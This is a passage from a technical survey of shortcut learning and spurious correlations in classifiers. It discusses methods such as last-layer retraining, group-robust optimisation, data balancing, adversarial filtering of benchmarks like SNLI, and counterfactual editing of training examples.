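The last layer of a classifier is a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. The method assumes that those layers have learned to detect both the bird and the background, and the last layer merely gives the background too much weight. If so, a modest amount of balanced data is enough to correct the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set and got results similar to those of group-robust optimisation.

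Held-out examples matter because a large network typically classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so a balanced selection of those images contains few mistakes for the last layer to learn from. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If that group has eight images, the set can include only eight from each of the others.

### Memorising the counterexamples

The high scores for group-robust optimisation came from networks that Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately kept from fitting the training data perfectly. They did this with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than the usual one, or by stopping after a single pass through the data. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds test images show how much this mattered:

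| | Standard training | Group-robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |

With the usual settings, both kinds of training reach 100% accuracy on every training group. The loss of the worst group is then close to zero, so group-robust optimisation has almost nothing left to improve. On CelebA it made no difference, with 41.1% for both. The paper describes the method as no improvement under these settings, which understates its Waterbirds result.

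The restrictions helped only when combined with group-robust optimisation. A standard network that can't fit all its training data fits the smallest groups worst, because they contribute least to the average loss, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% or 6.7%.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues then varied the size of the network, using reweighting throughout. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the images in its worst training group and 25.6% in its worst test group. Wider networks made no mistakes on the training images, but their error on the worst test group rose above 60%. The smallest groups had the highest error on new images. The researchers describe the wider networks as memorising each counterexample by some detail peculiar to that image, which doesn't help them classify any other.

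Their explanation is that a large network tends toward the rule that requires the least memorising. For example, the stop-sign collection from the first section has 980 ordinary images and 20 counterexamples. Suppose the sign is too blurred or distant to read in 5% of the images.

- A network that uses the red octagon has to memorise the 20 counterexamples.
- A network that looks for the sign itself has to memorise the 50 images in which it can't read the sign.

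The shortcut therefore requires less memorising. Reweighting doesn't change how many images either rule misclassifies. Subsampling to ten images per group leaves 40 images, of which the shortcut misclassifies 20 and the intended rule about two, so the intended rule now requires less memorising. By this simplified count, adding 32 more counterexamples would also work.

The researchers confirmed the pattern with 3,000 artificial data points, 90% of them in the majority groups. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when random noise replaced the spurious feature, the larger models did better than the small ones. Larger models therefore do worse only when the data contain a shortcut and few counterexamples to it.

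They also proved that for a simple linear classifier, under certain conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group, while a small one misclassifies less than a quarter. The proof assumes that counterexamples make up at most one in 2,001 training points. Counterexamples are about a hundred times more common in Waterbirds, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for realistic data.

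### A shortcut can win even against a perfect feature

The memorising argument assumes that the intended feature is sometimes hard to read. A related argument without that assumption concerns the *margin*, the distance between a classifier's decision boundary and the nearest training example. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, standard training without regularisation gradually approaches the rule with the largest margin. Sagawa and colleagues note that reweighting leads to the same rule, because the weights don't affect the final result when every example can be classified correctly.

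In a small hypothetical example, 100 images include 98 ordinary ones and two counterexamples: a stop sign without a red octagon, and a red octagon that is not a stop sign. A linear classifier has three kinds of input:

- The *sign* input is +0.1 if the image contains a stop sign and −0.1 if it doesn't. It is faint but always right.
- The *octagon* input is +1 if the image contains a red octagon and −1 if it doesn't. It is strong but wrong on the two counterexamples.
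- Each image also has a *private detail*, an input that is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. A particular cloud might play this role in a photograph.

The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign". The rule with the largest margin is the one that gets every total at least 1 away from zero on the correct side, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Two simple candidates are:

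| | Weight on sign | Weight on octagon | Weight on each counterexample's private detail | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shortcut plus memorising | 0 | 1 | 2 or −2 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

The intended rule needs a weight of 10 because its input is faint. The shortcut needs a weight of only 1, plus a correction of 2 for each counterexample, where 1 cancels the octagon's misleading contribution and 1 reaches the correct side. The shortcut therefore uses much smaller weights, even though the sign input is always correct.

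The exact solution mixes the two, with a weight of about 0.80 on the sign and 0.87 on the octagon, for a total of 8.0. It classifies all 100 training images correctly. But it misses a new stop sign without a red octagon, which scores 0.08 − 0.87 = −0.79, because the new image lacks the private details that corrected the scores of the training images.

Each additional counterexample makes memorising harder. If 18 of the 100 images are counterexamples, divided equally between the two kinds, the largest-margin rule still gets every new counterexample wrong, but with 20 it gets them right. Subsampling works with far fewer counterexamples. If the team keeps the two counterexamples and one image from each ordinary group, the octagon's weight drops to zero. This example makes subsampling look better than it would be in practice, since no network would learn to recognise stop signs from four real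 photographs.

Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) and Puli and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem more generally and argued that the preference for large margins can lead to shortcuts even when the intended feature predicts every label. The result depends on the scale of each feature in the input. If the sign input were ±1 instead of ±0.1, the intended rule would need a weight of only 1, and the preference for large margins would not lead the classifier to memorise anything.

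### The background comes first

Networks can also learn the shortcut before the intended feature, which makes the problem worse. Shah and colleagues (2020) documented simplicity bias, the tendency to favour simpler patterns described in the first section. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) observed it on Waterbirds in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Every few passes through the data, they showed a ResNet-50 the full training images of landbirds on land, then only the birds, then only the backgrounds. Its response to the backgrounds settled much earlier than its response to the birds.

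They also derived a condition for when this happens in a simplified model. Let α be the share of examples in the majority groups, and let β stand for the strength of each feature:

$$\beta_{\text{spurious}}\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_{\text{intended}}$$

With the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, the bracket equals 0.9, so the background comes first if it is at least about 11% stronger than the bird. With balanced groups, the bracket is zero and the condition cannot hold. During this early phase, the network's expected loss on the minority groups is higher than if it gave both answers equal probability.

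The theorem covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show which rule the network finally learns. But it suggests how the explanations are connected. After the early phase, the network has a low loss on the ordinary images, and most of the remaining error comes from about 240 images of birds on the unusual background. A large network can remove that error by memorising those images.

### Removing selected examples

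Subsampling drops images at random within each group. Other methods try to choose which images to drop, often without knowing the groups. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025) attributes much of a network's reliance on a shortcut to a small number of training examples and removes them. As Fazla and Hashemi summarise the finding, even a few examples in which the spurious feature is simple and the intended one is complex can make a network rely mostly on the shortcut. This is consistent with the memorising argument, because the shortcut correctly classifies a blurred stop sign that is still recognisably a red octagon, while a network using the intended rule would have to memorise that image.

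It is hard to tell which examples have a difficult intended feature. Difficulty scores usually measure the network's error on an example. Since the network learns the background first, these scores largely reflect the background. Fazla and Hashemi found that a widely used score changed considerably for the same bird when they removed the background from the dataset. An ordinary duck in a forest can therefore get a high difficulty score. This also complicates filtering with an adversarial model, which discards examples that a simple model classifies too easily.

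Fazla and Hashemi measure the two difficulties separately:

1. They train a first network and, after each pass, give more weight to the images with the lowest loss. This pushes it to learn the shortcut.
2. They freeze that network and train a second one. During training, they add the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs.
3. They add up each image's losses over the course of training, once for each network. The first total indicates how difficult the background is, and the second how difficult the bird is.
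4. They use both totals to select a small training set, and train an ordinary network on it.

The second step works because the first network already classifies most of the ordinary images correctly. If the first network gives a landbird on land a 95% probability of being a landbird, the second has little left to learn from that image. But if the first network gives a waterbird on land a 5% probability of being a waterbird, the second has to favour "waterbird" by 2.9 units of log-odds just to bring the combined probability to 50%, and it can do that only by using something other than the background.

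Fazla and Hashemi report that training on 10% of the Waterbirds training set, selected this way, improves worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training. They also claim better results than methods that use group labels. Their selection can't have been fully balanced, because 10% of the data is about 480 images, and equal groups would require 120 waterbirds on land, but the training set has only 56. Any advantage must therefore come partly from which images they chose within each group. No independent researchers appear to have tested the method yet.

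### With eight counterexamples per group

The original papers mostly tested these methods with hundreds of counterexamples, or with balanced validation sets. Delzer and Bender tested them under harsher conditions. Four of their five tasks used 800 training images and 200 validation images with a 98% correlation, so each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles, used 1,507 real images with their natural imbalance.

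The uncorrected networks show the memorising problem. On images of tissue from two hospitals, the network correctly classified every training image in all four groups, but only 9.2% of the images in its worst test group.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent, when the methods had correct group labels. "Sensitivity penalty" is RR-ClArC, which finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises the network for responding to it. "Generated counterexamples" is the teacher-based method from the previous section.

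| Task (and misleading feature) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group-robust optimisation | Sensitivity penalty | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer cells (hospital) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
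| Stage of follicles (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Last-layer retraining did little for the squares, where it had only 32 images to learn from. It scored best on the follicles, where it had 372, although the test set has only about 150 images and a few of them could change the ranking. Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on images the network had already seen so that every method would use the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Similarly, they applied group-robust optimisation to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although it normally replaces standard training from the start.

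Generated counterexamples did best overall, but this isn't independent confirmation. Bender helped to develop the method, and its average scores on these five tasks are identical to those in the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. The teacher was again a network trained on balanced data. The method failed on a second version of the cancer task, which had only one small group. Its worst-group accuracy there was 36.2%, compared with 42.1% for the uncorrected network and 75.6% for group-robust optimisation.

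Every method in the table except generated counterexamples needs group labels, which practitioners rarely have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels inferred by a tool called SpRAy. For each image, SpRAy maps the regions that influenced the network's answer, then clusters images with similar maps. Ideally, one cluster contains the images on which the network used the shortcut.

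The tool gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions of the tasks. It failed on both versions of the blond-hair task, where gender affects many parts of a face. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and the researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done that tuning. Results were generally worse with inferred labels than with correct ones. On the follicles, the uncorrected network's average accuracy over the four groups was 72.5%. The sensitivity penalty raised it to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with inferred ones.

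In a few cases the inferred labels gave better results than the correct ones, which Delzer and Bender see as a sign of instability. When a small group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. With so few images, a team can hardly tell which settings or which method worked best.

### Medical images with more data

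Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that simple balancing worked much better. They drew their training sets from pools of about 40,000 to 100,000 images, with a 95% correlation between the label and a known misleading feature. To rebalance the data, they repeated images from the small groups until the correlation weakened. They compared this with *disentanglement*, which splits a network's internal features into one part for the diagnosis and another for the misleading feature, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two.

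The hardest test reversed the correlation, so combinations that were rare in training made up 95% of the test images. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Distance correlation is one measure of dependence that the penalty can use.

| Task (and misleading feature) | Standard training | Rebalancing | Distance correlation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (thickness) | 88 | 97 | 92 | 98 |
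| Fluid around the lungs (sex) | 46 | 84 | 49 | 85 |
| Deposits in the retina (artificial filter) | 74 | 90 | 88 | 98 |

Rebalancing accounts for most of the improvement. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with disentanglement, but the evidence is uneven. On the chest X-rays, the extra point from adding disentanglement is well within the variation between runs. Another disentanglement method, which trains the network to make the misleading feature unpredictable, scored 72 on the X-rays when combined with rebalancing, clearly worse than rebalancing alone. The retinal images provide the strongest evidence for the combination, but the researchers had added the filter to those images themselves.

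These methods also make little difference unless the correlation is strong. On the digits, none of them substantially improved on standard training when the correlation was 85% or lower. At 98%, the best ones raised the score by 25 to 30 points.

Müller and Berens also tried to predict the misleading feature from the part of the network reserved for the diagnosis, where 50% accuracy would mean that no trace of the feature was left. On the X-rays, they could predict the patient's sex 85% of the time after standard training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. On the digits, stroke thickness was about as predictable after rebalancing (84%) as before (80%), although the network's accuracy now held up when the correlation reversed. A network can evidently retain information about a shortcut without basing its answers on it, and balancing the data mainly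 affects whether the network uses the shortcut.

All the remedies in this comparison used labels for a single misleading feature that the researchers already knew about. Müller and Berens caution that a network may switch to another shortcut once it can no longer use the first, echoing a warning in an earlier study of COVID-19 chest X-rays.

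## How far a dataset can be balanced

The methods above balance a dataset against one misleading feature that has already been identified. In text, almost any word can be such a feature, and a large collection contains tens of thousands of different words. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove all the spurious correlations at once. Their work improved several datasets, but it also led others to argue that complete balance is unattainable and probably undesirable.

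### When no single word may predict the label

Film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are mostly positive, so a program that sorts reviews can profit from the word. A competent reader also understands "not amazing" and a sarcastic "amazing", and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use this example to define a *competency problem*, a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, the condition is:

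$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

If no single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, carries information about the label, all of that information must come from the way features combine.

This standard is much stricter than those in the first section. It makes "amazing" spurious even though the link between the word and praise is real and holds for most reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. They rule it out because they want to know whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion, so their definition depends on that goal.

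### A small bias does not average out

People who write or select examples have habits, and Gardner and colleagues model the effect of these habits as rejection. Suppose a person draws reviews from an ideal source, where "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative ones. Whenever the word turns up in a negative review, the person discards that review with probability *r* and draws again. Out of 200 drawn reviews with the word, 100 are positive and all of them stay. Of the 100 negative ones, 100(1 − *r*) stay. The chance that a review with "amazing" is positive is now:

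$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{100}{100 + 100(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If people discard no unwelcome examples, 50% of the examples they keep are welcome ones. This share rises to 52.6% if they discard one unwelcome example in ten, and to 100% if they discard all of them. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results resemble those of many real biases, not that anyone works this way.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more reviews by the same process leaves the share at 52.6%. What changes is how closely the observed share matches that figure. If the word occurs *n* times, the variance of the observed share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. A standard test compares the observed share with 50%:

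$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, some of which would look suspicious by chance, so they set a strict threshold of roughly *z* = 5. The table shows what happens to a word with a rejection rate of 0.1.

| Occurrences of the word | Typical error in the observed share | Expected *z* | Share needed to reach *z* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.5 | 75.0% |
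| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.7 | 57.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.3 | 52.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 16.6 | 50.8% |

The bias becomes detectable at about 9,000 occurrences. With a rejection rate of 0.01, detecting it would take about 990,000. A bigger dataset will therefore fail the test on more words than a small one, even if its creators were no more careless.

A detectable correlation can still be of little use for prediction. A rule that labels every review containing this word positive is wrong 47.4% of the time, so one such word hardly matters. The worry is that a large network can combine thousands of these weak correlations.

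In a small dataset, irrelevant features can also match a class by chance. For a feature present in half of all examples regardless of class, *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives the probability that it has the same value in all *n* examples of a small class as 2^(1−*n*). With ten examples, that is one in 512, so about 55 of 28,000 such features would match all ten by chance. Examples of the other class can expose many of these matches, because about half of those examples will have the same value too.

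Using more annotators partly helps. Gardner and colleagues expect personal habits to cancel out across many people, but not habits everyone shares, such as those the instructions or the wider culture encourage.

### What the test found in SNLI

The best-studied case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 550,000 training pairs of sentences, each made up of a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label, as *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes.

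Workers found quick ways to write a hypothesis for each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For "entailment", the worker dropped the details and wrote that at least three people were on the dock. For "neutral", the worker gave the woman a motive, providing for her family, and for "contradiction", the worker added "not". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called such traces *annotation artefacts* and trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The right label depends on the premise, yet hypothesis-only classifiers reached as much as 67% on SNLI, about twice the score for always giving the most common label, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020).

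The word "nobody" appears in 2,381 training pairs, and 2,368 of them are contradictions. Other traces involve more than one word. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "dog" followed later by "sleeping" as a pattern that goes with one label 97.5% of the time.

Gardner and colleagues' test also detected very common words that are only slightly skewed towards one label, such as "for" and "to" (towards "neutral") and "there" and "near" (towards "entailment"). Earlier searches had missed these words because they ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label.

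To see whether networks use such words, the researchers gave a network trained on SNLI single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The network's average probability for the label was higher with the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for "entailment" was 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. The high-scoring words also probably included heavily skewed ones like "nobody", so the averages don't show how much a slight skew matters by itself.

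Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's test pairs and 88% on pairs with hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain patterns similar to those in the workers' hypotheses, but stronger. *idSCD* (2026) proposes that the full pattern of word-label correlations in a trained model could be used to identify which datasets it was trained on.

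### Filtering out the easy examples

Another approach uses a model to find artefacts. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this method, called *adversarial filtering*, to build multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. The designers start with the true ending and a large supply of machine-written false ones. They train a classifier on a random part of the questions and test whether it can spot the false endings in the rest. They replace the endings it spots easily with harder ones, split the data again at random, and repeat. *HellaSwag* (2019) explains that people then check the result and remove false endings that are plausible.

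*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a lighter version, AFLite, which works on existing data and needs no spare endings. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in detail. It has five steps:

1. Train a large network on a small part of the data, such as 10%, and discard that part.
2. Use the network to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
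3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one portion and test it on the other.
4. Score each example by how often the classifiers got it right when they had not trained on it.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and repeat from step 3 until few predictable examples remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

The strictest filter cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 92,000. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its filtered column uses filtered data for both training and testing. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019.

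| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 pairs | Filtered 92,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Removing five-sixths of the data at random lowered the network's accuracy by only four points, so most of the drop comes from which pairs the filter kept. But human accuracy also fell by ten points, and Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the filter may discard examples that are easy for good reasons. A model given only the hypothesis still scored 48.5%, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels, so even this filter left some artefacts in place.

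A milder filter, which kept 182,000 pairs, gave better evidence that filtering improves what a network learns. Le Bras and colleagues used HANS, a test in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. Training on the filtered pairs instead of all of SNLI raised accuracy on the test's three kinds of example from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy on seven other tests changed little, rising on four and falling on three.

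Filtering helped less with images. A network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet recognised 10.4% of the pictures in ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs. A network trained on a random 40% recognised 8.5%, and one trained on all of ImageNet recognised 20.6%, so discarding images lowered accuracy more than filtering raised it.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts examples by how a network's answers develop during training. For each example it records the average probability the network gives to the correct label over successive passes, and how much that probability varies. This separates three regions:

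- *Easy-to-learn* examples have a high, steady probability and help training to get going.
- *Ambiguous* examples have a probability that swings up and down. They contribute most to good performance on new kinds of data.
- *Hard-to-learn* examples have a low, steady probability, and they often turn out to be labelling errors.

The last region shows a risk of any method that keeps every example a model gets wrong. Gardner and colleagues ran their test on the ambiguous part of SNLI and found far fewer skewed words than in a random sample of the same size, including fewer slightly skewed ones. So filtering can weaken thousands of word correlations without anyone having to list them.

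### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

In 2022 Schwartz and Stanovsky turned the argument for competency problems against balancing itself. If "amazing" is spurious because a context can reverse its meaning, the same goes for pairs of words, since "very good" is praise but "not very good" is not. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with a four-line training set for recognising praise:

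| Text | Contains "not" | Contains "bad" | Negative? | Extra label needed to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| very bad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four words appears once in a positive text and once in a negative one, so the set meets the condition for a competency problem. A network can still classify every text correctly by memorising the word pairs. It would then misclassify "not very good" as positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it would have no basis for classifying "good" by itself.

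The obvious fix is to balance the pairs of features too. The fourth column follows the XOR rule, so it is 1 if exactly one of the two features is present. To balance the pairs, the designers must add an example with the opposite label for each line, as in the last column. Each combination of the two features then appears once with each label, so no rule based on them can do better than chance. The pairs fully determined the label in the original four lines, and balancing them removes that information.

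With real text, designers could add longer examples, such as "not very good" to offset "very good". But the three-word combinations would then predict the label and need balancing too. Once the designers have balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the text no longer predicts the label, so a model has nothing to learn from it. The 28,000 distinct words in SNLI can form about 392 million pairs, although most of them never occur.

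The argument covers only the two extremes. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balance would remove the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones. The XOR table also shows that a predictive pair can be the intended feature rather than a shortcut, so someone has to decide at what point combinations of words count as meaning rather than artefacts.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested how balancing single words affects pairs of adjacent words. They weighted the training examples to try to make each common word equally associated with every label, covering between 3,770 and 6,854 words per dataset. This increased the imbalance in MultiNLI, which had little already, but reduced it in SNLI, QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them) and QQP (pairs of possibly duplicate questions). The table gives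 the average imbalance in percentage points, for all the words and for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words.

| | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

The pairs became less balanced in all three datasets. Networks trained on the reweighted data also kept much of their bias. On SNLI and QQP, they were still more accurate when a skewed word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another, and the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. On QNLI, pretrained networks showed only weak signs of bias before reweighting and no clear bias after it.

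Serrano and colleagues suspect that the word pairs bring the single-word bias back. They also mention that reweighting gives rare examples more weight without making them more varied. Another possible reason, discussed in the previous section, is that weights have little effect on the final rule once a large network can fit every training example. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against reweighting than against adding new examples.

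### The race between datasets and models

Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to the history of filtered benchmarks. Designers removed the examples that existing models could easily solve, larger models solved the new version within a year or two, and designers then filtered more strictly. The table gives Schwartz and Stanovsky's figures for four benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test that involves simple arithmetic.

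| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 47% | 93% |
| DROP (2019) | 47 F1 | 88 F1 |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 79% | 90% |

The scores alone don't show how the later models achieved them. The models may have found subtler artefacts, as Schwartz and Stanovsky believe, or they may have become better at the task. Le Bras and colleagues' results give some support to the first explanation. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on SNLI filtered with its own features, but 78.9% when the filtering used an older, weaker network. A filter evidently removes artefacts that its own model can detect but leaves some that a stronger model can use.

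### Are some of these correlations worth keeping?

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Speakers leave most of what they mean unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift or that elephants are usually taller than zebras. A dataset in which gifts brought joy and misery equally often would keep a model from learning the default about gifts.

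A default can fail without any sign in the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky's main example was that a model asked for the president of the United States should answer "Joe Biden" unless the context suggests otherwise. That answer went out of date in January 2025. They also mention that people often take Istanbul for the capital of Turkey, because a country's largest city is often its capital. Such errors matter little for a film review, but far more when a system decides on a loan. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they think designers have good reason to balance a correlation away as far as possible.

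They also concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations, improves performance on new data and makes training cheaper. Their objection is to treating it as a complete solution. They suggest three alternatives, none of which they claim as new:

- Designers could add text in which context changes the meaning, including negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor. A model that understands "not" can handle "not amazing" without having to forget what "amazing" means.
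- Models could decline to answer, or ask a question, when the text doesn't settle the matter. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer says that, to their great surprise, a film was different from what they had expected. The sentence is neither praise nor complaint, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise".
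- Developers could rely on a general language model with few or no task-specific examples, so that it never sees most annotation artefacts. It may still have absorbed other correlations from the web text it first trained on.

### Making the bias worse on purpose

If some bias will always remain, a nearly balanced dataset hides it. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) therefore propose making the training sets of research benchmarks more biased by removing the counterexamples, then testing only on counterexamples. A model can then do well only if it has learned more than the shortcut. They don't recommend deliberately collecting biased data, and their method only re-sorts existing datasets.

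They identified counterexamples in three ways. The first took the hard-to-learn examples from dataset cartography. The second took examples that were hard for a network given only part of the input, such as the hypothesis. The third, which had the largest effect, grouped similar examples into ten clusters and took those whose label was in the minority in their cluster. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent on QQP, MultiNLI and two inference datasets whose makers had tried to limit such biases. The ordinary test scores after biased training are averages over all three methods.

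| | Ordinary test, full training | Ordinary test, biased training | Counterexamples, full training | Counterexamples, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.4 | 88.4 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| QQP | 92.0 | 88.3 | 73.5 | 31.3 |
| WANLI | 76.2 | 74.9 | 60.2 | 25.8 |
| ANLI | 55.4 | 51.2 | 44.3 | 12.3 |

The change barely affected accuracy on the ordinary test but sharply reduced accuracy on the counterexamples. The 31.3% on QQP is clearly worse than guessing between its two possible answers, so the network was following the biased pattern even where that pattern gave the wrong answer. Removing the same number of training examples at random had almost no effect. Two standard remedies, one of which trained only on ambiguous examples, raised the scores on MultiNLI and QQP by less than two points.

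Putting 20% of the counterexamples back closed about half of the gap. Further additions helped much less, and even with 70% restored, the network still did worse than with full training. Reif and Schwartz take this as a reason to collect data carefully and to look for better training methods.

Absolute scores on these tests are hard to interpret because the counterexamples are also harder for other reasons, and some are probably mislabelled. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, testing models on three versions of the same 582 biographies, edited where necessary. In one version, a chosen cue matches the label as often as in training (95% of the time), in another the link is reversed, and in the third the cue is uninformative. Since the underlying texts are the same, any difference in score between versions should come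 from the cue or the editing.

Other recent work still balances the training data, but against a single cue. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trains language models by trial and error on exam questions that come with a claim about which answer most people choose. The claim is right for half of the questions and wrong for the rest, so that the model learns neither to follow it nor to do the opposite. However, the claim remains a useful cue because the questions come from MMLU-Pro, where most have ten options. A model that always followed the claim would score 50%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

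## Editing examples so that the label changes

Balancing the words in a text dataset leaves combinations of words unbalanced. Another approach is to have an editor make *counterfactual edits*, changing just enough of each example to change its correct label. Everything the editor leaves alone then appears with both labels, including cues that nobody has listed. Training on these edits makes models much better at classifying edited examples, but on ordinary examples from new sources, it has often helped no more than training on the same number of unedited examples.

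### Rewriting film reviews and sentence pairs

The best-known datasets of this kind come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They hired American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to edit IMDb film reviews and sentence pairs from SNLI. Of the 713 workers who took part, 518 made edits that appear in the final datasets. Workers editing a film review were told to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes.

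One reviewer described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film three stars out of ten. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from three stars to eight. The editor left "sports" in place, so the word now appears in both a negative review and a positive one.

Each sentence pair received four edits. Workers rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise. In this example, the premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows in surprise:

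| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The man has no glasses. (original) | Contradiction |
| The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |

Three other workers checked the label of each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Workers earned $0.65 per edit, which took four or five minutes, and $0.15 per check. The whole collection cost $10,778, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 edits in the final datasets.

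### Results on reviews and inference

After training on 1,700 unedited reviews, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight scored 80.0% on unedited reviews but only 51.0%, about chance, on edited ones. It had learned that "romantic" suggests a good review and "horror" a bad one. Editors rarely changed such words, so they no longer predicted the label in the combined data. After training on both versions, the classifier scored 83.7% on unedited reviews and 87.3% on edited ones.

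The edits also improved accuracy on text from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model twice, once on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and once on 3,400 unedited reviews. They tested the models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. The half-edited set gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, a slightly older relative of RoBERTa, accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

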